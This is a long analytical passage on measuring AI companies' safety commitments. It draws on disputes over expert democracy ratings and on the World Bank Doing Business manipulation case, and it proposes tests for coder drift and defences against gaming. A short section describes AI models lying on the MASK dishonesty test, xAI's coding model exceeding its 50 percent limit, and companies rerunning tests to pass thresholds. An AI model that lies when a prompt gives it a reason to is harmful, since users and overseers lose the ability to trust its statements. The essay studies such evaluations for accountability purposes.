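In the second model, a leader can attack democracy blatantly, such as by cancelling an election, or subtly, such as by pressuring judges. Experts may notice subtle attacks that factual indicators miss. Leaders might turn to subtler methods because the penalty for open attacks has risen, but a higher penalty should also deter some leaders altogether and so reduce the total number of attacks. Leaders might instead have become better at subtle methods, but then they should be winning more elections by larger margins, which they are not doing.

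Little and Meng acknowledge a gap in this argument. Leaders may have governed worse and become less popular, then used subtle methods to make up for the lost votes. Election results would then stay level while democracy declined. Little and Meng knew of no evidence that this had happened.

### Signs of pessimism among the experts

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, looked for signs that its experts had become more pessimistic:

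- A shared bias should lower scores in most countries and on most questions. But only a minority of countries clearly declined, and within those countries ratings of censorship and civil society fell more often than ratings of elections.
- Pessimistic experts should go back and lower their old ratings. The few changes that experts made didn't lean towards pessimism.
- Countries' scores should increasingly move together. One-year changes have, if anything, become less alike than they used to be.
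- Bias might show up as disagreement between experts. On a fairly factual question, about election boycotts, disagreement followed no pattern. On the vague question of whether an election was free and fair, experts disagreed more about recent years.

These tests make a large, uniform bias unlikely, but they could miss a smaller or uneven one. News coverage concentrates on certain countries and on topics such as press freedom, so any bias it caused would probably be uneven. On a five-point scale, slightly stricter experts would change their answers only for countries near the boundary between two levels. Experts whose standards have risen may never reread their old ratings, and if all the experts shift together, they will disagree no more than before.

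Bright Line Watch regularly surveys political scientists at American universities about democracy. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by members of the project, found that experts who answered its surveys often were no gloomier about American democracy than those who answered rarely. In October 2022, experts who never used Twitter gave American democracy 65 out of 100, those who used it without posting regularly about democracy gave 68, and those who posted about democracy at least weekly gave 66.

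A mid-2023 survey of 544 experts included questions about V-Dem designed with Little and Meng. Forty-four of the experts had coded for V-Dem and another 16 had declined an invitation. Invited experts gave higher average ratings than the others to 12 of 13 countries, and experts willing to code gave higher ratings than the unwilling to all 13. V-Dem therefore doesn't seem to attract unusually pessimistic American academics. But this series of surveys began in 2017, after the supposed bias would have started to grow, and comparing experts with one another can't show whether the whole profession has become more pessimistic. The American public is a partly independent benchmark. The experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and this gap did not shrink between 2017 and 2023.

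*Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (Weidmann 2023) examined whether vivid recent events affect how coders rate the past. In their reply to the critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng report that the study found no sign of greater pessimism after such events. They praise all three studies but note that none directly tests for a bias that all coders share and that changes over time.

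### The judgement inside factual indicators

Knutsen and colleagues also questioned how objective the factual indicators were. In one of Little and Meng's main sources, a dataset on elections, two people coded about a fifth of the cases. They agreed 83 percent of the time on average, ranging from 58 to 98 percent depending on the question. Even for election results, coders must decide how to count independents, which round to use and which source to believe.

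An indicator can also be easy to code but measure the wrong thing. Knutsen and colleagues give the extreme example of calling a country democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". Anyone could apply that rule, but it would classify North Korea as a democracy.

Little and Meng's index gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. China was scored on only four of the twelve indicators, all of them easy to score highly on, and its constitution contained term limits. Little and Meng had warned against using the index for single countries, so the example doesn't refute their claim about global trends, but it does show that a government could do a lot of damage before some of the indicators fell. On one scale of electoral competition, for instance, a country reaches the top level once its largest party wins less than 75 percent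 of the seats.

The missing data are a more serious problem for the global trend. In 11 percent of country-years, at least half of the indicators were missing, and countries whose V-Dem scores were falling were more likely to have gaps. The global average therefore left out some of the decline. Little and Meng answered that the gaps often come from dictatorships that hold no elections, and took this as a reason to study democracies and autocracies separately. That is sensible, but the global average would still leave out part of the decline.

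Freedom House replied that the democratic decline is mostly outside elections. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia reports that Freedom House's ratings of the electoral process have stayed fairly level since 2005, while freedom of expression, the rule of law and freedom of association have deteriorated. She also shows that a count of attacks on journalists can miss the suppression of independent media. In Russia, 31 journalists were killed before 2010 and six afterwards, yet by 2022 independent Russian media survived only abroad. Nicaragua had two murders of journalists since 1993 and two journalists in prison, but the government closed 20 independent outlets in 2021 and seized newspapers' ink and paper.

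Gorokhovskaia adds that Freedom House's analysts need evidence of an event's effects before they change a score, so a change in mood alone shouldn't lower it. But the rule doesn't help if analysts hear about more events than they used to, which is one way Little and Meng think a shared bias could grow.

### Predicting expert scores from facts

Weitzel and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict each democracy index from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares and changes of government. This meant they didn't have to decide in advance how much each fact matters. They used only data from before 2000, when few people were writing about democratic backsliding, so expectations of it could hardly have affected the ratings. They then gave the model the facts for later years. Its predictions show roughly how experts before 2000 would have scored those years.

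| Index (global average, 0 to 1) | Peak since 2001 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, actual | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 |
| V-Dem, predicted from facts | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted from facts | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

The prediction for V-Dem also falls, though later and by less than a third as much. Polity's scores, which end in 2018, stayed close to their prediction. Freedom House's scores diverged from their prediction soon after 2005. In its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that such changes affected its standards, and think its scores are probably unreliable for measuring change over time.

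Some of the gap could arise because the facts the model uses are mostly about elections, so a government that silences the press without gaining votes barely changes the prediction. Weitzel and colleagues doubt that censorship could be severe without affecting elections. Still, the model did predict earlier downturns, in the 1970s and between the world wars, so it can detect a decline that shows up in those facts.

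### Pessimism about the world and ratings of one country

In the closest study of the experts themselves, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible. Little and Meng commented on the design. Eighty-eight percent of the experts thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country.

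To test whether believing the world was in decline led experts to see decline in their own country, the researchers randomly varied the order of the questions. About half the experts answered the question about the world first, which should have made them think of global decline when they rated their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), these experts rated their country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.02, so there may have been no effect.

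The experts also rated trends in restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with global democracy. Those who had first thought about the world were gloomier about restaurants by 0.08, with an interval that excluded zero. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep democracy in their own country separate from their general mood. But the intervals for restaurants and democracy overlap heavily, so the results don't show that experts keep their mood out of democracy ratings any better than out of restaurant ratings. The experiment also relied on one survey question, which is a weak substitute for ten years of news.

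Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' views with changes in their V-Dem ratings of their country between 2012 and 2023. Those changes were more strongly related to views of the country's own trend than to views of the global trend. They conclude that global pessimism plays at most a minor role in the ratings.

Their figures fit that conclusion if one compares the effect with the whole rating scale, but less well if one compares it with the decline. The experts' average view of the global trend was 0.18, whereas someone who saw no change would answer 0.5. For the indicators in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, a difference of 1 in that view went with a difference of 0.09 in how the ratings had changed. If that relationship were entirely causal, the experts' pessimism would have lowered the ratings by

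(0.5 − 0.18) × 0.09 ≈ 0.03

The average change in these ratings was also −0.03. The relationship is probably not entirely causal, because an expert who sees her own country decline may conclude that the world is declining too. But a small bias could still explain much of a small decline.

### What remains open

Both sides accept that electoral competition has not declined on average and that some countries have become less democratic. They also agree that the result depends on whether democracy means mainly elections or includes civil liberties. Nobody has shown how much of the fall in the experts' scores, if any, comes from a shared change in their standards. Case studies can't settle this. Little and Meng calculate that even if case studies showed that experts had marked ten countries down by a fifth of the scale, this would explain a fall of only 0.01 in the global average.

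The evidence that civil liberties have really declined in a number of countries is stronger than the evidence for any precise global figure. Little and Meng are right that a fall this small needs stronger evidence than researchers have usually demanded. But their factual indicators barely measure civil liberties, so they can't show that civil liberties have held steady.

A direct test would give today's experts the same evidence that earlier experts had and compare the two sets of ratings. This is nearly impossible for ratings of democracy, because anyone who now rates Turkey as it was in 2005 knows what happened afterwards. The test can be used for an index of AI commitments because a safety framework from 2023 still contains exactly the same words.

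### Four tests for drifting standards

**Rating old texts again.** Each year, the coders should rate a fixed set of old wordings mixed in with the new ones. For coders who took part in both rounds,

drift = average of (this year's rating of an old text − the original rating of the same text)

Suppose the coders gave a pause clause 3.0 in 2026. In 2029, they give the same clause 2.6 and its replacement 2.2. Half of the 0.8 fall between the published scores is drift in the coders' scoring, because the original clause lost 0.4 without any change to its text.

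With ten coders and twelve old wordings, the 95 percent interval for the drift would extend about a quarter of a point either way. This assumes that a coder's two ratings of one wording typically differ by 0.7 points at random, and that individual coders' drift varies by about 0.3 points around the panel's average. A test this precise could detect a drift of half a point but would often miss one of 0.1.

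When a coder rates the same text lower the second time, her standards may have drifted, or she may have corrected a mistake. After the argument over whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, she might realise that a clause she had thought firm has a looser reading. The sentences that coders copy out to support their ratings help distinguish the two cases. If she now cites a sentence she had overlooked, she has probably corrected a mistake. If she cites the same sentence and explains it the same way but gives a lower score, her standards have probably changed.

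The hidden duplicates in each round, which appear under different invented company names, provide a baseline for the first test. If a coder's two scores for the same framework differ by half a point within a week, they will probably differ by as much over three years, even if her standards haven't drifted. One copy should come early in the round and the other late, to detect coders who become harsher after reading many weak frameworks.

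**Repeated vignettes.** The index can also reuse vignettes, such as the one about Company K, from year to year. Coders may remember their earlier answers, so it needs a bank of them. Each coder gets a different selection each year, while the panel as a whole covers the same bank. Comparing the vignettes with the old texts helps to identify the cause of a change:

| Old texts | Vignettes | Most likely explanation |
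|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | Lower than before | Coders' standards have risen |
| Lower than before | Unchanged | Coders have changed their view of the companies, or noticed something new in the texts |
| Unchanged | Lower than before | The vignettes have become a poor guide to real texts |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of drift, so a lower score for a new text probably reflects the text |

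**Coders' views on AI risk.** Before each round, coders should say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether they think companies in general are weakening their commitments. Analysts can then check whether more pessimistic coders report more weakening. With only twelve coders, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be clearly different from zero. If all twelve become more pessimistic together, comparing them with one another won't show whether that affected their coding.

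Asking the same questions every year partly solves this. If coders who are one point gloomier on a five-point scale tend to rate changes 0.1 lower, and the panel has become two points gloomier since the index began, the shared bias could be about 0.2. This is the same calculation as for the V-Dem experts and has the same weakness, because the coders might have become gloomier by reading weaker frameworks.

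An experiment can test whether coders see decline because they expect it. An editor writes ten pairs of texts that demand exactly the same thing in different words. One text in each pair is labeled as newer, at random, and each coder chooses the weaker text. Coders who expect decline will tend to choose the "newer" one. Twelve coders would make 120 choices, enough to detect a bias if they chose the "newer" text much more than 60 percent of the time. The people running the index should tell coders when they join that some of the material is invented.

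### Factual indicators for AI developers

Facts that don't depend on the coders' standards provide another check. Little and Meng mention a model of human rights abuses by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which allows coders' standards to change over time. It works only because some of its variables aren't subject to changing standards. An index of AI commitments could begin with these three:

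| Indicator | What it misses | Judgement hidden in it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from publishing a model's evaluation results to releasing the model | Whether the tests were good, and whether a bad result could have stopped the release | Which document counts as the results, and whether a limited preview is a release |
| Whether a report promised by a certain date appeared on time | What the report contains and how much the company redacted | Whether the published document is the one the company promised |
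| Number of exceptions to a duty | How broad each exception is | Whether a condition limits the duty or counts as an exception to it |

*Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025), a philosopher's review of the dispute, separates three meanings of "objective": the observer is detached, the method is sound, and the result gets something right about the world. A count of exceptions could do well on the first two and badly on the third. For example, Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals still counted as one after it had become much broader. A company could also improve its count by merging two narrow exceptions into a single broad one. An exception inside a definition, like Meta's, might not be counted at all.

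The number of days by which documentation is late can depend on a fact that outsiders don't have, such as which model Google's updated Deep Think ran on. If it was Gemini 3 Pro, documentation already existed at launch, but if it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the documentation came a week late. Coders should record both figures and the reason for the doubt.

Checking whether a company published the reports it promised still takes judgment. For example, somebody has to decide which later models are capable enough to require the sabotage report that Anthropic promised. A company that promises nothing can't miss a deadline, so the index should publish the number of promises due alongside the share that the company kept. It should also record how late each overdue report is, because a three-day delay is a very different failure from never publishing the report.

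For all three indicators, two research assistants should code every case independently and publish how often they agreed. The index should also record "nothing published" as an outcome and count it separately, because leaving out missing results can hide a decline. Suppose four companies publish their evaluation results 10, 8, 6 and 0 days before release, an average of 6. If the fourth company stops publishing, the average rises to 8 and the industry seems to have improved.

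There are too few versions to train a model like the one Weitzel and colleagues used, so the comparison with expert ratings must be simpler. If the experts' ratings fall while the factual indicators stay level, the coders' standards could again have drifted, or companies could be weakening their commitments in subtler ways. The tests with old texts and vignettes can help rule out drift. To check for subtler weakening, coders should look at what the factual indicators don't cover, such as definitions and the breadth of exceptions.

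Little and Meng's reasoning about elections suggests one more check. A company that weakens a pause commitment presumably wants to be able to release models without delay, so a shorter time between the end of training and release might indicate that it is using that freedom. But outsiders seldom know when training ended, and the time could also shrink because testing has become more efficient. The index's compilers could ask companies for the date training ended and record which ones decline to give it.

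## How rated companies can game an index, and how to resist it

The tests for drifting standards assume that nobody is trying to distort the ratings. But once a rating affects a company's reputation, the company may game it by trying to improve the rating without improving what it measures. The company, or someone who funds the index, may also pressure the people who produce the ratings. Better questions help against gaming, but they don't protect coders from a boss who pressures them to change an answer.

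The World Bank's *Doing Business* report had both problems. The Bank later commissioned an outside investigation and internal audits, which produced an unusually detailed record of what went wrong.

### What governments did to climb a ranking

The first *Doing Business* report appeared in 2004, and the World Bank soon began ranking countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. The 2020 edition covered 190 countries and 41 indicators, such as the number of days it takes to register a company. The Bank averaged the indicators within each of ten topics, weighted the topics equally, and ranked countries by their total scores. Local lawyers, accountants and officials answered the Bank's questions about a hypothetical firm that obeyed every rule.

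The Bank ranked countries to create pressure for reform. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 Bank staff paper: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". In response, Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia's president set a target of 40th. By 2015, more than 50 countries had reform committees that used the indicators.

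Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average. Countries without them made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Each reform was also worth about 1.03 places to a country with a committee, compared with 0.55 to one without. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees helped governments choose reforms strategically. That is plausible, but the researchers had no dates for the committees' formation, so some reforms may have come before the committees.

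Choosing reforms to improve a ranking isn't always gaming. If a government makes it quicker to register a company, firms benefit whatever its motive. The problem arises when the score improves but firms notice no difference. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes a country that thoroughly streamlined its construction permits, yet businesses reported that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe at the end of the process.

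An outside panel that reviewed the index found more general signs of the same problem. Its report, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), cites a comparison in which the index's figures for the time needed to start a business had almost no correlation with what firms reported. The panel also heard that some governments made minor technical changes that could raise their rank with little effort. Still, the Independent Evaluation Group found that several governments, including Morocco's, later used their new committees to tackle problems the index didn't cover. An index of AI commitments could do similar good, even if companies adopted better rules only to improve their scores.

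### How the Bank's staff changed the scores

The Bank hired the lawyers Machen, Jones and colleagues to investigate. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), reconstructs the events from emails, interviews and building-access records.

In October 2017, a draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about their country's rank for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised it to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but that rule would have helped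 other countries too.

In the end, a small group looked for scores that were open to reasonable question and could be changed with the least damage to the rest of the data. One score concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and it was unique to China, so staff could give China more credit for it without affecting any other country. Together with two other changes, this raised China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th place.

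Staff could have defended the new score for the loan law on its merits, but it was manipulation because they picked it for its effect on the ranking. The same could happen in an index of AI commitments if coders met again over an ambiguous clause and changed its score from a 2 to a 3 to improve a company's ranking. Publishing the coders' first independent ratings would make such a change visible.

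For the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then was a director at the Bank, told staff to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. They checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the index scored. Djankov had publicly predicted that the advice would improve the country's results.

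Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local experts who supplied its data. Staff checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had them leave three out. He also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He argued that both decisions made the report more accurate. There were no written rules on when staff could discount suspicious data or how much notice a change in method required, so supposed safeguards against gaming could be used to change a country's score.

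Several of those involved dispute this account. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (Devex, *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition, but emails and access records contradicted him. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they stressed that they were not accusing Chinese or other government officials of misconduct. On their account, the officials lobbied, as officials often do, and people inside the Bank did the damage because they wanted to please those officials.

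Staff knew the changes were wrong. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) records that auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had manipulated it. They did not report it at the time because they feared retaliation. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States.

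The auditors also counted 112 changes that staff had made to three editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank. Only nine lacked a properly documented reason, and staff later reported those same nine as irregularities. A rule requiring a written reason for every score change would therefore have flagged all nine.

Outside the Bank, governments also put pressure on the people who supplied the data. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed local experts how to answer. None of these cases is publicly documented, so nobody knows how common they were. V-Dem faces a similar risk, which is one reason it keeps its experts' names secret.

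### The end of the index and plans for a new one

Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, and the Bank paused the report that summer. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the report and would work on a new approach.

A 2013 review had already recommended dropping the overall ranking. The Bank refused, arguing that the ranking attracted interest and led to more detailed discussions. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, recalls expressing deep concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. Countries in the middle of the ranking had such similar scores that a tiny change could move one several places, as China's case shows.

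Alfaro and colleagues repeated the advice to drop the overall score and the ranking. They also wanted the Bank to:

- guarantee anonymity to everyone who supplied data
- publish each anonymised answer along with the code that turned answers into scores
- stop selling advice on how to raise scores
- appoint a permanent outside board to reproduce the results before publication.

The World Bank planned to release a replacement for Doing Business in about two years, drawing on the panel's review, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021). Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank’s Doing Business Index* (2022) describes a draft design that followed the panel in giving a more balanced picture of public and private interests. This change would make the index fairer, but it would not by itself protect staff from their managers.

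### A thin legal document beside a detailed voluntary one

AI companies write the rules that an index would rate, so they can improve their scores in ways that governments couldn't. For example, a company could put strong promises in one document and its legal duties in another.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with that framework, because it was designed to be easy to meet. She expects other companies to do the same.

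A company can also have a more innocent reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legally binding one. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If that penalty applied to every sentence of the voluntary policy, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. A voluntary document lets a company set itself harder goals, and may still restrain it if employees and the public take it seriously.

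The split is still a problem for anyone rating the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. That is reasonable for a study of what companies say they will do, but a reader could easily assume that California can enforce the commitments behind Anthropic's score. An index should rate both documents on the same questions and publish both scores. If the voluntary policy gets a 3 on a question and the legal document gets a 0, readers can see that the company could drop the commitment without breaking the law.

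### xAI and the 50 percent limit

A company can get around a numerical threshold by arguing that it doesn't apply or by aiming to score just inside it. xAI's August 2025 framework set a 50 percent limit on dishonesty, measured with MASK, which tests whether a model lies when a prompt gives it a reason to.

A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. People rely less on a coding model for general information, but Gallagher replies that such models often act with little supervision, which arguably makes losing control of one more likely. The index's coders should record a reinterpretation if a reasonable reader could find an exception for specialised models in the August text, and a breach otherwise.

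xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49 percent and says this was just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49 percent was the dishonesty rate. The model therefore passed, but by a margin that may be smaller than the test's random error. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, the 95 percent interval around a result of 49 percent runs from about 46 to 52 percent.

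A company can also improve its chances by testing repeatedly and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model's true rate is 51 percent, so it should fail. On a 1,000-question test, it would still score below 50 percent about 26 percent of the time. With five independent tests, the company would have a 78 percent chance of at least one pass. There is no evidence that xAI did this, and some honest results will always fall just inside a limit. An index should therefore record how far each result was from the threshold and how many times the company ran the test. Many results just inside the limits and few just outside would be much stronger evidence of gaming than any single result.

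xAI also removed some thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and the August framework no longer included them. Nobody can break a draft, so this was not a breach, but it is another reason for the archive to keep drafts.

### Vague promises, longer documents and unanswered questions

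Suppose a company makes ten checkable promises and keeps eight, for a compliance rate of 80 percent. It then rewrites the two it broke so that it only "aims to" do those things. The next year it keeps all eight remaining promises and scores 100 percent, though its conduct hasn't changed.

Stelling and colleagues accept that some of this discretion may be pragmatic, given the technical uncertainty, but they score phrases such as "may consider" lower than firm commitments because outsiders can't use them to predict or check what a company will do. In this example, the change is visible in the number of checkable promises, which falls from ten to eight.

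A company can also raise its score by writing a longer framework. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and they acknowledge that they assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get a high mark for setting capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. It could get another for promising an outside audit, then hire a weak auditor. Once a scoring guide is public, a company can add a paragraph for each criterion. Governments used the Bank's memos on how to improve their scores in much the same way.

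The best defence is to ask what a rule would require in a particular situation, as in the codebook's pause question. A paragraph about "robust governance processes" adds nothing to the score on that question unless it changes what the company must do when a dangerous model is ready before its safeguards.

Companies can also game surveys by answering the flattering questions and skipping the rest. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index did not complete its survey. If an index averages only the answers it receives, companies lose no points for skipping questions. But scoring every missing answer as zero may penalize a company that had a good security reason for not answering.

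Publishing the range of possible scores avoids both problems. Suppose a company answers six of ten questions and averages 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average across all ten lies between 0.48, if the missing answers all deserve 0, and 0.88, if they all deserve 1. The company can narrow the range by answering more questions. If it says "we can't disclose this", the index should accept that response and publish the stated reason, but not narrow the range.

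### The incentive not to promise anything

If an index counts only weakened commitments, a company's safest course is never to promise much. The table shows an invented example on the 0–4 scale for pause commitments.

| Company | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (no framework) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company A looks worst if the index reports only change, although it still has the strongest commitment. The differences between real companies are large enough for this to matter. Before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored it highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. Anthropic's score could have halved and still been about twice Cohere's, but a log of weakenings would have shown only Anthropic's fall.

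The same incentive applies to new promises. Suppose a promise raises a company's score by *g* for as long as it stands, and withdrawing it brings an extra penalty of *k*. If the company sees a chance *q* that it will have to withdraw the promise, making it helps the company's score on average only if

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *k*

If the index gives no credit for having a commitment, *g* is zero and a company does better to avoid any promise it might withdraw. If *g* and *k* are equal, a promise is worth making as long as the chance of withdrawing it is below half. If *k* is three times *g*, the chance must be below a quarter. A heavy penalty therefore leads companies to make fewer promises, but the ones they make are more dependable.

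An index can largely avoid this problem by always showing the level and the change together. A company that withdraws a promise then loses the credit it had gained, and readers can see the fall, but it doesn't end up below a company that never promised anything. The drawback is that a result like "Company A weakened its pause commitment but still has the strongest one" is harder for a newspaper to report than a simple ranking.

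A league table would also not show a decline if all twelve companies weakened their commitments equally, because every rank would stay the same. Scores based on fixed descriptions would show it.

### Defences against gaming and pressure

Most defences against gaming cost something, and some make it easier for the index's own staff to manipulate the results.

Keeping some indicators secret until after the companies have published their frameworks makes it harder for them to write the frameworks to fit the questions. But secrecy also lets staff choose questions that hurt a particular company, much as Djankov brought forward a change that hurt Azerbaijan. The designers can prevent this by writing the secret questions in advance and publishing a hash of the file, as the archive does for saved documents. Anyone can then check that the questions they release are the original ones. Each year's secret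 questions should make up only a small part of the index and be scored separately until coders have also applied them to the older frameworks.

Random audits guard against both dangers. Outside reviewers could check a random sample of ratings against their sources, or ask a company to prove a random sample of its factual claims. Suppose a company makes 100 claims and five are false. Checking 20 at random gives a 68 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking 40 raises it to 93 percent. The main obstacle is access, because an index has no legal power to see a company's records. If a company refuses to provide proof, the index should keep the claim in its data and label it "unverified".

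Publishing the data and code lets outsiders find errors and test other weights, but it also shows companies the easiest way to gain a point. On balance, publishing is worthwhile because companies with large policy teams could probably work out much of the scoring anyway, while critics and smaller companies could not.

An index also has to pay its staff without depending on anyone who has a stake in the result. The rule against taking money from rated companies should also cover their major investors, as well as campaigners who need the companies to look bad. It would reduce the risk to raise multi-year funding from several sources, publish a list of donors, and give them no say over questions or scores, though this may mean a smaller budget.

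The people who produce the index should not advise companies on their frameworks either, even for free. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, helped the AI company G42 write its framework and then ranked it third of twelve. The study discloses this and gives reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's, and nothing suggests that it is wrong. Even so, readers shouldn't have to wonder whether SaferAI's involvement affected the score. A ban would deprive companies of some of the best available advice, so the index could publish general guidance that all of them can use.

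Companies should have a right of reply, because outsiders make mistakes about them. This conflicts with Machen and colleagues' suggestion to keep rankings within the *Doing Business* team until the report was final. An index can reconcile the two by sending each company only the factual entries about itself, such as quotations and dates, without scores. The company would have two weeks to propose corrections and support them with documents. A coder who had not worked on the entry would decide whether to accept them, and the index would publish the original entry, the company's reply and the reason for the decision.

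After that, the scores should be frozen, and any later change should require a published reason and approval from two people. Staff under pressure also need to be able to tell someone who does not report to the director. An outside board could hear these complaints, and it should have the power to delay publication.

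## Whether the existing graded indices meet these standards

Several organisations already publish graded indices, which give AI developers scores or letter grades. None of these indices was designed to measure whether developers weaken their safety commitments, but readers who see a company's grade fall will assume that the company has become less careful, so it matters why grades change. The points to check are those covered so far: what the index measures, its evidence, its coders, whether it publishes their disagreements, how it combines their ratings, how uncertain the results are, whether scores from different years are comparable, and how independent the raters are.

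### Seven reviewers and one letter per domain

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers the widest range of topics. In the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside safety tests, and a survey of the companies, then sent it to the reviewers in grading sheets.

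Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

The evidence is the best part of the index. The institute publishes its grading sheets, which run to about 85 pages and often cite page numbers for claims about a framework. The institute also acknowledges the sheets' limits. It can't verify what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume official reports are true. It often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and it left out some important topics, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely publish information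 about them.

The grades are much harder to check. The sheet for safety frameworks covers thirteen topics, from how a company models threats to who audits it. Each reviewer gives one letter grade for all of them, whereas V-Dem's experts would answer separate questions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and gives no margin of error, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose C or that half chose B and half chose D.

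The institute defends this approach because it lets experts emphasise whatever they consider most critical. This is fair if the aim is an overall expert opinion, since any fixed set of weights would also be open to dispute. However, the institute concedes that discretion conflicts with consistency. The grades for safety frameworks are an example. On the written scale, an F means "no credible framework". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet both received a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework with numerical thresholds, received a D, only one step higher.

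### Comparing two editions

The Future of Life Institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so readers can follow each company over time. The table compares the summer scores with those in the institute's Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
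| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – | No |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, and its grade in the summary table dropped from a C+ to a C, though the text of the same report still lists a C+. The institute seems to have rounded every score in the table down to the next letter grade, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+, Anthropic would have received a B-, and neither xAI nor DeepSeek would have failed.

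Outsiders don't know how much the reviewers disagree, but under rough assumptions, a change of 0.03 is well within the margin of error. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each domain score then has a standard error of 0.25, and the average of six domains has a standard error of about 0.10 if the errors in different domains are independent. Most of the panel stayed the same, so the errors in the two editions are probably correlated. If that correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the change is about 0.065, and the 95 percent interval for OpenAI's change runs from −0.16 to +0.10.

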